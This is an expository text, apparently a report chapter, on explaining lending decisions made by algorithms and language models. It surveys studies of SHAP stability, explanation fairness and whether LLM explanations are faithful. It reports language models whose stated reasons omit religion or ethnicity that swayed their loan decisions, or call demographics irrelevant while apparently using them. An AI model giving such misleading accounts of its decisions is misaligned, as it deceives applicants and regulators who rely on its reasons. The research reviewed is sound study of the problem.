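Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to check whether decisions flip in one direction more often than chance would explain. The test uses only the pairs in which the two copies got different decisions. If religion made no difference, these flips should go either way about equally often, so a large imbalance is evidence that it did. Testing many factors would produce some large imbalances by chance, so the researchers divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors tested.

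The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but moving it would change little. Of the factors that flipped any decisions, only about 8% were mentioned in between 20% and 40% of the flipped cases. Most were mentioned either in more than half of those cases or in fewer than one in ten.

A language model read 30 of the applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposed factors that might sway a loan officer. Other language models wrote the paired copies, threw out factors whose copies differed in too many other ways, and judged whether the factor appeared in the reasons. For the loan task, 152 candidate factors remained.

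### Religion, sex and writing style in loan decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the test on seven models and three tasks: hiring, university admissions and loan approval. For loans, they generated 2,500 synthetic applications from a public data set. The table shows, in percentage points, the effects on loan approval that passed both parts of the test.

| Model | Approved more often, with the reason rarely cited |
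|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | Women +2.1; good English +3.5; formal tone +3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | Good English +4.8; formal tone +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Women +2.8 and +2.7; good English +2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Women +1.7 and +1.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | Women +2.1 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | Women +2.2; minority-sounding names +2.2; racial minorities +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Ethnic minorities +6.0; racial minorities +3.7; religious minorities +3.7 |

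If a model has two figures for women, they come from two ways of signalling sex in the application. An attribute missing from a model's row may still have affected that model's decisions, because the model may have cited it too often for it to count as unverbalized.

The religion result for Claude Sonnet 4 is based on all 2,500 pairs. In one pair, the financial details were identical, but a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation turned a refusal into an approval. The model's explanation for the refusal treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem, while its explanation for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither explanation cited religion. The model cited religion in 12.4% of all the flipped decisions.

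The 12.4% probably understates how often the model cited religion when it mattered. The models' outputs were partly random, so the same application could get different decisions on two tries. A gap of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means about 92 more flips in favour of minority religions than against them. By the usual formula for McNemar's test, the reported significance level implies about 350 flips in all, perhaps 220 in favour and 130 against. Many of these were probably chance, and an explanation is right not to cite religion if religion had nothing to do with the flip.

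Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the ethnicity results. The same calculation gives about 150 flips in 1,490 pairs, about 120 of which favoured the minority applicant, yet the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of flipped decisions. In one pair, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a large loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model's reasons included an income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan, and its reasons included the same income as "a strong income level".

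### How far the loan results can be trusted

The test works fairly well on cases where the answer is known. Arcuschin and colleagues told one model to favour certain applicants and hide the preference, and the test detected this in 34 of 40 cases. In another 40 cases they told the model to state its preference openly, and the test correctly excluded all of them. The language model that judged whether reasons cited a factor agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. Most of its mistakes were finding mentions where the humans saw none, which would lead the test to miss some omissions.

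The effects are small, and some are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's preference for women runs from −0.9 to +4.2 points. The method for calculating the intervals seems to ignore the pairing of the applications, which would make them too wide, but the evidence for any single small effect is still weak. When the researchers repeated the loan task five times with Gemma 3 12B, they found a sex effect every time and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. They never found effects in opposite directions.

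"Bias" here means any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. US law forbids lenders to use race or religion, whichever group benefits, but writing style is a less clear case. Every effect of sex, race or ethnicity favoured women or minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, though they have no direct evidence.

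The definition also counts a factor as cited when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes noted an applicant's demographic details and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details did affect the decision, the model would be falsely denying their influence, which is worse than not mentioning them, yet they could be left off the list of unverbalized biases. Grok's single entry in the table therefore doesn't show that its explanations are the most faithful.

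These applications were all synthetic, but Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, started from real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023, all for homes in neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made 8,373 pairs by copying each application and changing the neighbourhood to a mostly White one with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models had to approve or deny each version and explain any denial by choosing from the nine standard reasons that US mortgage lenders report.

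Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York under Llama-3.1-8B. The results for race and ethnicity in the synthetic applications went in the opposite direction. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models and different signals, a neighbourhood's make-up in one and the applicant's own identity in the other. But they make it unsafe to assume that hidden effects in lending favour minorities. Some of the gap could also come from neighbourhood income, which could differ by up to 10% between matched neighbourhoods.

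The models in this study could not have named the neighbourhood as a reason even if they had used it, because none of the nine codes covers it except "other". The neighbourhood still affected the codes they chose. Mistral-7B denied both versions at almost the same rate, but when it denied both, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group. The differences were modest. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 2.46 reasons, compared with 2.27 for the other version. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help, and they widened the gap in the use of "other", the reason an applicant can do least about.

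### Whether a model's explanations help predict its decisions

An explanation that leaves something out can still be useful. In a side experiment on the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with another model built on the same base. Roughly 100 factors significantly affected each model's decisions, and all but three of them appeared in its reasons more than 30% of the time. This is a low threshold, since a factor could pass it and still go unmentioned in most of the decisions it flipped. But the result suggests that the reasons contain a good deal of true information.

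Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to measure how much. They reason that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their test, a model answers a question about a person and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and has to predict what the first model will say about a similar person. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

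$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. A score of 1 means the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it misleads. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them. The explanations removed 9.6 of the 27.5 percentage points of error, which gives an NSG of about 0.35.

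Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models with five predictors on 7,000 pairs of questions. The similar cases came from real data sets and differed from the originals in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. None of the seven data sets was about lending, though one covered people's income and another covered the results of a bank's marketing campaign.

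Much of the gain doesn't depend on a model explaining itself. Predictors still did well when Mayne and colleagues swapped in an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Models' own explanations produced the larger gain in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. However, most of the benefit evidently comes from seeing a sensible argument for the answer. Predictors also tended to expect the answer to change when it did not, and explanations from any model could help correct that.

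Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong when given it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. "Misleading" may be slightly too strong, since the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too. But some cases are hard to excuse. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it violated that principle by swerving into the men.

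### Why both findings can hold

Suppose a language model applies Ana's table of points exactly, except that in 4 of every 100 cases it reverses the decision because of the applicant's religion. Its explanation gives the table but doesn't mention religion. Anyone who relied on this explanation would predict 96 of 100 decisions correctly. If a predictor without the explanation got 72 right, the gain would be 24 out of a possible 28, or 86%. No model that Mayne and colleagues tested came close to that gain, yet this explanation omits the influence of religion, which a regulator would be looking for.

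Predictive gain is an average over many cases, while the paired test checks for particular factors that the reasons omit. Explanations can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not give enough assurance when the worst cases matter.

The subject matter also affects how misleading explanations are. In the income data set, changes in sex, race or age did not make highly misleading explanations more likely, while changes in education and occupation did. A model has little reason to avoid mentioning sex when guessing incomes in a 1994 census, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the loan results. On the moral dilemmas, where such characteristics are more sensitive, the average gain was only 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes data set. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so its explanations made predictions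 considerably worse. Lending decisions probably resemble the census task when they depend on debt and income, and the dilemmas when they depend on religion or ethnicity.

Even a correct prediction may not help the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that language models, like people, name only some of the causes, and that a true reason may still give the applicant no recourse.

### Do some groups get worse explanations?

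A person's religion or sex could also affect how well a model explains a decision about them without changing the decision itself. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) tested this with 80 short scenarios, 20 of them about credit. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. Veldanda changed the name or another sign of the person's group and compared the two explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. Testing five models gave 400 pairs of explanations.

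All eight measures showed differences, with extremely small p-values. Explanation lengths differed by 30 words on average, with a median of 13.5. These results are much weaker than they look, because the test used only the size of each difference and ignored its direction. Two different explanations will almost always differ in length, so a test of whether the typical difference exceeds zero will nearly always find that it does. The study describes no control pairs in which both names come from the same group. Without them, we can't tell how much of the 30-word difference comes from group membership and how much any change of name would produce.

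Comparisons that keep the direction of the difference are more informative and show much smaller differences. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct points than those for Christians, but this result comes from 40 pairs across eight scenarios, only two of them about credit. Differences between racial minorities and White people were not significant. Of 25 such comparisons, 4 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

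The largest differences came from Qwen3 32B, which sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another. This may be partly a technical fault, because Veldanda capped each response at 512 tokens and then deleted any preliminary reasoning, so long reasoning could have left little room for the explanation. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, had no significant effect on length, tone or reading difficulty in the two models he tried them on.

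In a study published in November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues used a stronger design. They took people whom a scoring model had rejected in four data sets, one of them on credit, and had five language models turn each person's SHAP values into a letter. They gave the language models the person's true protected attribute, such as sex or age, in one version, no protected attributes in another, and a swapped attribute in a third. Everything else about the person stayed the same, so they could trace a difference between the versions to the attribute.

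Particular feature values tended to trigger plausible but false statements in some letters. If those values were more common in one group, that group got more false statements, even when the language model was not told who belonged to it. Other differences appeared only when the model was told a person's group. It then explained less to groups that have faced discrimination or are stereotyped as getting poor results, or wrote to them more negatively. A more accurate language model removed the differences in false statements, and withholding group membership removed most of the others, so neither measure was enough alone.

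The credit sample consisted of 100 refused applicants from 1970s Germany. Only two of them were not foreign workers, so the sample provides very little evidence about differences by nationality. Still, a lender could easily act on these findings, since a letter about SHAP values for income and loan size can be written without knowing the applicant's sex.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

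If a model's reasons omit something that influenced it, one remedy is to make the reasons more complete. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, do the reverse and change the decision to fit the reasons. The method, from September 2026, works without access to the inside of the model:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
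2. A second language model lists the facts in the question and marks those that the explanation credits.
3. The second model deletes all the other facts.
4. The first model answers the shortened question afresh, and this becomes the final answer.

If the lender had used this method, it would have removed the sentence about religion from the application before the final decision, because the first explanation did not cite it, and nobody would have needed to suspect in advance that religion mattered.

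Luo and colleagues first tried the method on factual questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that the user leans towards one of the answers. They measured the correlation between each fact's influence on the answer and how often the explanation credited it. This correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for the model Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The perfect score they report for admitting the use of hints follows automatically, because the method deletes every hint that the explanation doesn't credit.

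Planted hints are easy to find and remove. A harder test used 100 questions written to bring out social stereotypes. For Qwen3.5-27B, the number of influential but uncredited facts fell from 12 to 6. It did not fall for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, because its explanations credited different facts each time it answered the same question. The method therefore deleted different things on each run and created about as many new hidden influences as it removed. Predictive gain, Mayne and colleagues' measure, fell from 0.054 to 0.041 for the larger model, though the margins of error overlap.

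The method doesn't address stated reasons that had no influence on the decision, and it relies on the second model to find and delete the right facts. It also assumes that each fact can be deleted separately. In a loan application, deleting a sentence about the applicant's religion may leave a name that suggests it, and a casual tone or poor English can't be deleted like a single fact because it runs through the whole text.

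Luo and colleagues did not test the method on loans, where it could also harm applicants. An explanation of Ana's refusal would naturally cite her income and the size of the loan, since those counted against her. The method would then delete her clean payment record, the one fact in her favour, before the model made its final decision.

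## Explanations that change when generated again

Luo and colleagues found that one small language model attributed its answer to different facts each time it answered the same question. SHAP explanations can change in a similar way, even if the scoring model stays the same and gives Ana 40 points every time. Martens and colleagues call such explanations unstable. Unstable explanations can still be faithful, because each version may describe the model correctly while giving Ana a different main reason for her refusal.

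### Where chance enters

The first source of randomness is the training of the lender's model. A neural network starts with random weights and processes the training cases in random order, while gradient boosting may build each tree from a random part of the data. The random seed determines these random choices. If the lender retrains the model with a different seed, the new model may predict equally well but rely on somewhat different features.

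Next, the software randomly draws SHAP's background data, the past applicants it compares Ana with. A lender may have tens of thousands of past applicants, but Hwang and colleagues note that SHAP's official tutorials often use only 100 rows. After a second draw, SHAP would compare Ana with a different set of 100 people.

The software also has to choose which combinations of features to try. Sixteen features have 65,536 combinations, and SHAP would have to run the model on each one once for every background row, so it usually tries only a sample. This makes no difference to Ana, because her points add up, but it could affect Dana, whose short credit history counts +5 if it joins first and −5 if it joins last. A program that sampled only one order would report +5 or −5 instead of the average, which is 0. Sampling is unnecessary with two features, but 16 features can join in about 21 trillion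 orders.

### Two valid explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank compares Ana with two types of past applicant, P and Q, who all scored 60 points. Type P has a low income, no late payments and a small loan. Type Q has a high income, no late payments and a large loan. The software draws three of these past applicants at random as background rows.

| Rows drawn | Average score | Ana's income | Ana's payment record | Ana's loan size | Total |
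|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, P, Q | 60 | −6.7 | 0 | −13.3 | −20 |
| P, Q, Q | 60 | −13.3 | 0 | −6.7 | −20 |

In the first run, the comparison applicants average (10 + 10 + 30)/3 = 16.7 points for income. Ana has 10, so her income counts −6.7. They average 13.3 points for loan size and she has 0, so her loan size counts −13.3. In the second run, these two attributions are swapped. Both runs' attributions add up to −20, the difference between Ana's 40 points and the average of 60, and both follow the SHAP formula exactly for the rows drawn. Yet a bank that reported only the main reason would give the size of her loan after the first run and her income after the second.

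How much a larger draw helps depends on how far apart the two reasons' values are for the whole pool. If the bank's pool is 60% P and 40% Q, those values are −12 for loan size and −8 for income. A draw of three rows puts them in the wrong order 35% of the time, and a draw of 101 rows only about 2% of the time. If the pool is half P and half Q, both values are −10. A draw of 101 rows will then give two almost equal numbers, but either reason is still equally likely to come first.

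### Other reasons why explanations disagree

Explanations of the same refusal can also differ for reasons other than SHAP's random sampling, and people often confuse these cases.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The random draws within one method | The model, the applicant and the method | SHAP blames Ana's loan size in one run and her income in the next |
| The explanation method | The model and the applicant | SHAP gives Ana's clean payment record +4 points, but a counterfactual explanation never mentions it |
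| The model | The applicant and the method | The bank retrains its model, and the new one refuses Ana because of her short job tenure instead of her income |

When SHAP and a counterfactual explanation differ, running either again won't resolve the difference, because they measure different things. When two equally accurate models produce different explanations, both explanations may be faithful, and the bank has to explain the model it used. The catalogue's definition of "unstable" covers only changes that occur with the same data and model. Hwang and colleagues define explanation multiplicity more broadly to include changes due to retraining, so they varied the model and the explanation procedure separately in their experiment.

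### How often the main reason changed

Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for training the model and drawing the background data, and varied one while holding the other fixed. Two of their four data sets, German Credit with 988 applicants and Give Me Some Credit with 45,000 borrowers, were about credit. The others were about income and diabetes. They trained five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. For each person in the test set, they generated five explanations, each with 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of explanations.

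They measured disagreement in three main ways. The usual measure is the distance between two sets of SHAP values: take the difference for each feature, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. The top-three measure ignores the values and asks whether the same features come out on top. If *A* and *B* are the two top-three sets, it is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This gives 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. The rank measure compares the full lists from the top down and gives the first places the most weight. For a list of three features like Ana's, swapping the first two gives 0.33 and swapping the last two gives 0.11. Hwang and colleagues used randomly generated explanations to set thresholds for what counted as a large disagreement.

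Five explanation runs on the same FT-Transformer, using the Give Me Some Credit data, often gave different results. The leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, and the top three features differed in 49%. For 67.7% of borrowers, the five runs did not all give the same leading feature. But almost no pairs exceeded the distance threshold.

Part of this contrast comes from the thresholds. The distance threshold assumes that the sizes of the contributions add up to 0.4, and its formula gives about 0.125 for this data set. The model's output is a probability, and explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from one that used all the training data, so two runs could hardly ever be 0.125 apart. The top-three threshold is so low that any change in the set exceeds it. But the 42.9% doesn't depend on a threshold, and Ana's case shows how the main reason can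 change even when the distance is tiny. If one draw has 51 P and 50 Q and the next has 50 P and 51 Q, her income goes from −9.9 to −10.1 and her loan size goes from −10.1 to −9.9. The main reason changes from loan size to income, although the two explanations are less than 0.3 points apart.

The 42.9% rate on Give Me Some Credit was an extreme case. With the same kind of model, the leading feature changed in only 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on the diabetes data. The 42.9% also covers all 9,000 borrowers in the test set. Only 6.7% of borrowers in the data fell seriously behind on their debts, so a lender would presumably have approved most of them and not had to give them an explanation. The rate among refused applicants could be higher or lower.

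On the two smaller data sets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, while on the two larger ones it generally changed them less. This would make sense if models trained on little data differ more from one another.

Explanations were generally more stable when the predicted probability was above 0.9 or below 0.1 than when it was near 0.5. But several kinds of model showed the opposite pattern on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, so a lender could not assume that a confident prediction would have a stable explanation. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the contributions may all be small in such cases, so a slight fluctuation can reorder them.

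### A hundred models with nearly the same accuracy

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, looked only at retraining. They turned data on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan into 79 features and trained 100 gradient boosting models with the same settings but different seeds. The models were almost equally good, as each had a probability between 0.774 and 0.781 of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Lin and Wang explained each model with a version of SHAP made for trees and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value across accounts.

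| Feature | Rank across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96 models, 2nd in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | 1st in 4, 2nd in 93, 3rd in 3 |
| September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |

They summed up the agreement with a statistic called Kendall's *W*. For *m* rankings of *n* features,

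$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Adding up each feature's ranks across all the models gives its total, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. *W* is 1 if all the models agree and 0 if every feature has the same total. Lin and Wang report a *W* of 0.98 for all 79 features, 0.93 for the top five and 0.34 for six features of middling importance.

The 0.34 exaggerates the instability, because Lin and Wang picked those six features for having the most varied ranks. The 0.98 is also too favorable, since many of the 79 features describe rare events. For example, an eight-month payment delay in April applied to only two of 30,000 accounts and ranked last in every model. But the pattern is plausible. Lin and Wang think that dominant features enter the trees early whatever the seed, while small changes decide which middling features are included.

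These rankings average over all accounts, so they don't show how often one person's main reason changed. A feature that ranks 30th overall can still be the main reason for a particular refusal. Lin and Wang therefore advise lenders to test mid-ranked features for stability before citing them in adverse action notices. This advice is sensible because a lender normally has only one data set, and Cickovic and Serafino warn that a ranking from a single model run can be highly misleading.

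Lin and Wang also suggest averaging the rankings over many models. That may help someone who wants to know what generally predicts default, but it is a risky way to choose the reasons given in a refusal letter. If the bank refused Ana based on one model, a feature that model barely used could still rank high in an average over 100 models and end up in her letter.

In the Taiwanese data, 22% of accounts defaulted. Explanations may be less stable where defaults are rarer. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Lin and Wang, 2025) found that SHAP values became less consistent as the imbalance between defaulters and other borrowers grew. This might partly explain the results on Give Me Some Credit, but Hwang and colleagues did not test whether it does.

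### More background data

The simplest way to make SHAP values more stable is to draw more background rows. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this on a neural network that predicted deaths among intensive care patients, drawing 100 random backgrounds of each size. When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, the total variance of the SHAP values for age fell from 153 to 11. In theory, ten times as many rows should cut the variance to about a tenth, but the standard deviation only to about a third. The exact order of the features still varied with 1,000 rows, most of all in the middle of the ranking.

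Hwang and colleagues found a similar improvement on Give Me Some Credit. With 1,600 background rows instead of 100, the share of pairs of runs with different top-three features fell from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, almost no pairs differed when the background was the entire training set. For a neural network on German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with the entire training set. The background was the same in every run, so the differences probably arose because the software tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations of features. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) addresses this problem by selecting combinations layer by layer.

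The time SHAP takes rises in proportion to the number of background rows. With 100 rows, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to generate one explanation for each of the 9,000 borrowers, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. With 1,600 rows, it would take about 16 days for everyone, but only two and a half minutes for one person. That is probably fast enough for a lender that needs reasons for a single refusal.

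It can also work out roughly how much sampling a particular case needs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, treat the order of two features as a hypothesis to test. If the features' estimated values are *φ*ᵢ and *φ*ⱼ, and a single draw has variance *σ*ᵢ² for one and *σ*ⱼ² for the other, the number of draws needed for each feature at the 5% level is about

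$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

For Ana, with a pool of 60% P and 40% Q, the two values are 4 points apart and each variance is 96, so about 46 draws are enough. With 51% P and 49% Q, the values are 0.4 points apart and about 4,800 draws are needed. The formula assumes separate draws for each feature. One of Goldwasser and Hooker's procedures keeps sampling until it confirms the top ranks or reaches a set limit. If it reaches the limit, the lender has good reason to treat the features as roughly equal and report both.

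Such cases seem common. Goldwasser and Hooker also checked ordinary SHAP runs on 30 people from the German Credit data, again with a neural network. For more than a quarter of the people, they could not confirm even the top-ranked feature at the 5% significance level.

### Exact calculation for tree models

Lenders that use decision trees can calculate exact SHAP values without sampling background rows or combinations of features. A tree sends each applicant through a series of yes/no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds the output. Only the features on the path to a leaf can affect whether an applicant reaches it. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, group the background rows by their answers along each path and count the rows in each group. Their program then uses these counts to calculate SHAP values from the whole background.

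The program took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor to explain 3 million rows, using 5 million background rows and 127 features. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. The program became impractical for trees more than about 12 questions deep, but *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) extended it to a depth of 21. Nobody knows a comparably efficient way to calculate exact Shapley values for neural networks in general.

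Hwang and colleagues used the same general-purpose SHAP methods for all their models to keep the comparison fair. The variation they found between runs on tree models is largely avoidable, because SHAP values for these models can be calculated exactly. But exact calculation doesn't remove the effects of retraining, and the lender still has to decide whom to compare the applicant with.

### Fixed seeds and clustered backgrounds

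A lender can also make its explanations repeatable by always using the same seed. If the bank's seed always draws P, P and Q, the bank will give Ana her loan size as the reason every time she asks. This helps an auditor reproduce the letter, but it doesn't bring the explanation any closer to the values for the whole pool, and it hides that the bank would have given her income as the reason with another seed. A bank could also try several seeds and keep the one whose reasons it liked best, which would be a form of cherry-picking.

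K-Means clustering sorts the training data into groups of similar applicants and replaces each group with one typical applicant. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, this made repeated explanations much more alike. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the explanations were about three to eight times as far from the one based on all the training data as explanations based on random rows were. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

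Suppose P earns $2,000 a month and asks for $8,000, while Q earns $5,000 and asks for $14,000. A simple version of clustering merges them into an average applicant who earns $3,500 and asks for $11,000. Compared with this applicant, who has a high income and a large loan, Ana loses all 20 points on income and none on loan size. The result is the same every time, but a pool with equal numbers of P and Q would give −10 for income and −10 for loan size. Hwang and colleagues point out that clustering changes the comparison group and so answers a different question. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the average applicant doesn't exist, so the comparison is of little interest to a real one.

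### Reporting several runs

Hwang and colleagues recommend distributional reporting: run the explanation several times and report how much the results vary. They give an example from German Credit, an applicant whom the FT-Transformer rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. These are the results of five runs:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
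| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

As a rough standard, Hwang and colleagues count a feature as stable if it reaches the top three in at least four of the five runs. None of this applicant's features met that standard, which is unusual, as the median applicant in the same data had three that did. But a lender that ran SHAP only once would not know whether an applicant's top features were stable.

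The extra runs need not use more background rows than one large run. A SHAP value is an average over background rows, so if the software tries every combination of features, averaging five runs of 100 rows gives the same values as one run with all 500. Ana's two runs average to −10 for income and −10 for loan size, the same as one run with all six rows would have given. The lender also learns how much the values vary by splitting the rows into separate runs.

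### When a changed reason matters to the applicant

If two reasons carry nearly equal weight and the letter gives both, their order matters little. This is true of the German applicant's savings and checking accounts, which have median values of 0.055 and 0.050. The variation matters more for "existing credits", which had a median value of only 0.004 but in one run had a value of 0.084 and ranked second. If the lender had used only that run, the applicant might have paid off other loans for very little benefit.

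Even an exact tie between reasons can matter if the letter gives only one. Ana's income and loan size may count equally against her, but she can change only the loan size. If the random draw puts income first, she may wait months for a loan she could have had at once by asking for less.

A counterfactual explanation that mentioned the loan would protect Ana from this kind of chance, because it doesn't depend on any comparison applicants. But if the bank retrains its model before she applies again, a loan of $10,000 may no longer be small enough.

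## Explanations that lay readers cannot use

An explanation can be faithful to the model and come out the same on every run, yet still be no use to the person who receives it. Suppose the bank sends Ana her SHAP values:

| | Your details | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of comparison applicants | | 56 |
| Monthly income | $2,800 | −10 |
| Payment record | No late payments | +4 |
| Loan size | $12,000 | −10 |
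| Your score | | 40 |

All of these numbers are correct, but Ana can't interpret them without knowing several things the table leaves out. The table has an average of 56 at the top, called the baseline, which she could easily mistake for the pass mark. The pass mark is 50 and isn't shown. She also has to know that a minus sign means a feature lowered her score. If the bank's model produced a probability of default instead of a score, a minus sign would count in her favor.

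The units are even more misleading. Ana's income counts −10 points, but raising it to $3,000 would add 20, because the −10 compares her with an average applicant, who gets only 20 of the 30 points available. If the pass mark were 55, a reader who thought a higher income could add only 10 points would conclude that Ana had to change both her income and her loan, although either change alone would take her to 60. The table also doesn't work as advice, because it omits the figures she needs, $3,000 and $10,000, and doesn't show which of the two features she can change.

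### What makes an explanation incoherent

Martens and colleagues count complexity as only one kind of incoherence. An explanation can also conflict with the reader's beliefs without showing why, or its parts may not fit together.

In one of their invented cases, a credit officer receives SHAP values for the 20 most important features. The officer doesn't know what the values mean and believes that only income can justify a refusal, so he or she ignores the model, although it would have improved the bank's lending. A shorter list would have been less overwhelming, but if it still included features other than income, the officer would probably still have ignored the model unless someone had shown why those features help to predict default.

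A true explanation of an unfair or odd model ought to surprise people, but it should also explain what surprises them. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn SHAP values into short narratives, including one about a loan applicant whom their model rejected. The applicant had paid back existing loans on time, yet credit history counted against them. Most readers would expect punctual repayment to help, but the narrative said only that the AI "notes some risk associated with this factor", without explaining why.

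Dana's SHAP values are an example of parts that don't fit together, since they are supposed to explain a refusal but neither value counts against her.

### How much to tell an applicant

Irrelevant and unnecessary explanations mostly fail because they give the wrong amount of information. In the catalogue's example, an applicant who was $200 short on income receives a list of 100 features. Cutting the list to three wouldn't solve the problem, because a SHAP value for income doesn't show how much more income the applicant needs.

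A short explanation can also have too little detail. "Insufficient income" would be a true reason for refusing Ana's loan, but she wouldn't learn that she was only $200 short or that a smaller loan would be approved.

Sometimes it is best to give no explanation. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit card company that explains to customers why it did not flag their purchases as fraud. At one cent per explanation and 100 million transactions a day, the company would spend $1 million a day on explanations that customers don't want.

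Lenders could ask applicants how much they want to know, but people's preferences are an unreliable guide to what helps them. The best evidence comes from a large experiment published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator.

### The Financial Conduct Authority experiment

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, February 2025) reports how 8,860 UK adults judged five imaginary credit card applications. Participants saw each applicant's details, the decision and a letter explaining it. They had to imagine being the applicant and either accept or challenge the decision, and they earned money for correct answers.

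The decisions came from a small decision tree, which the researchers had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were refusals with different errors:

- The algorithm used wrong data, a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- It relied only on one debt collection account and ignored everything else, including an income of £180,000.
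- It failed to consider relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of letter. The control group's letter listed six facts that the lender held about the applicant, with their sources, the averages for past applicants, and a warning that the algorithm did not always consider all six facts. A second group saw only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval. A third group saw the same with sources and averages added, and a fourth group also saw the exact decision rule.

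The table gives the percentage of correct judgements in the control group and the differences from it in percentage points.

| Decision | Data held (control) | Factors used | Factors used, with averages and sources | The same, plus decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
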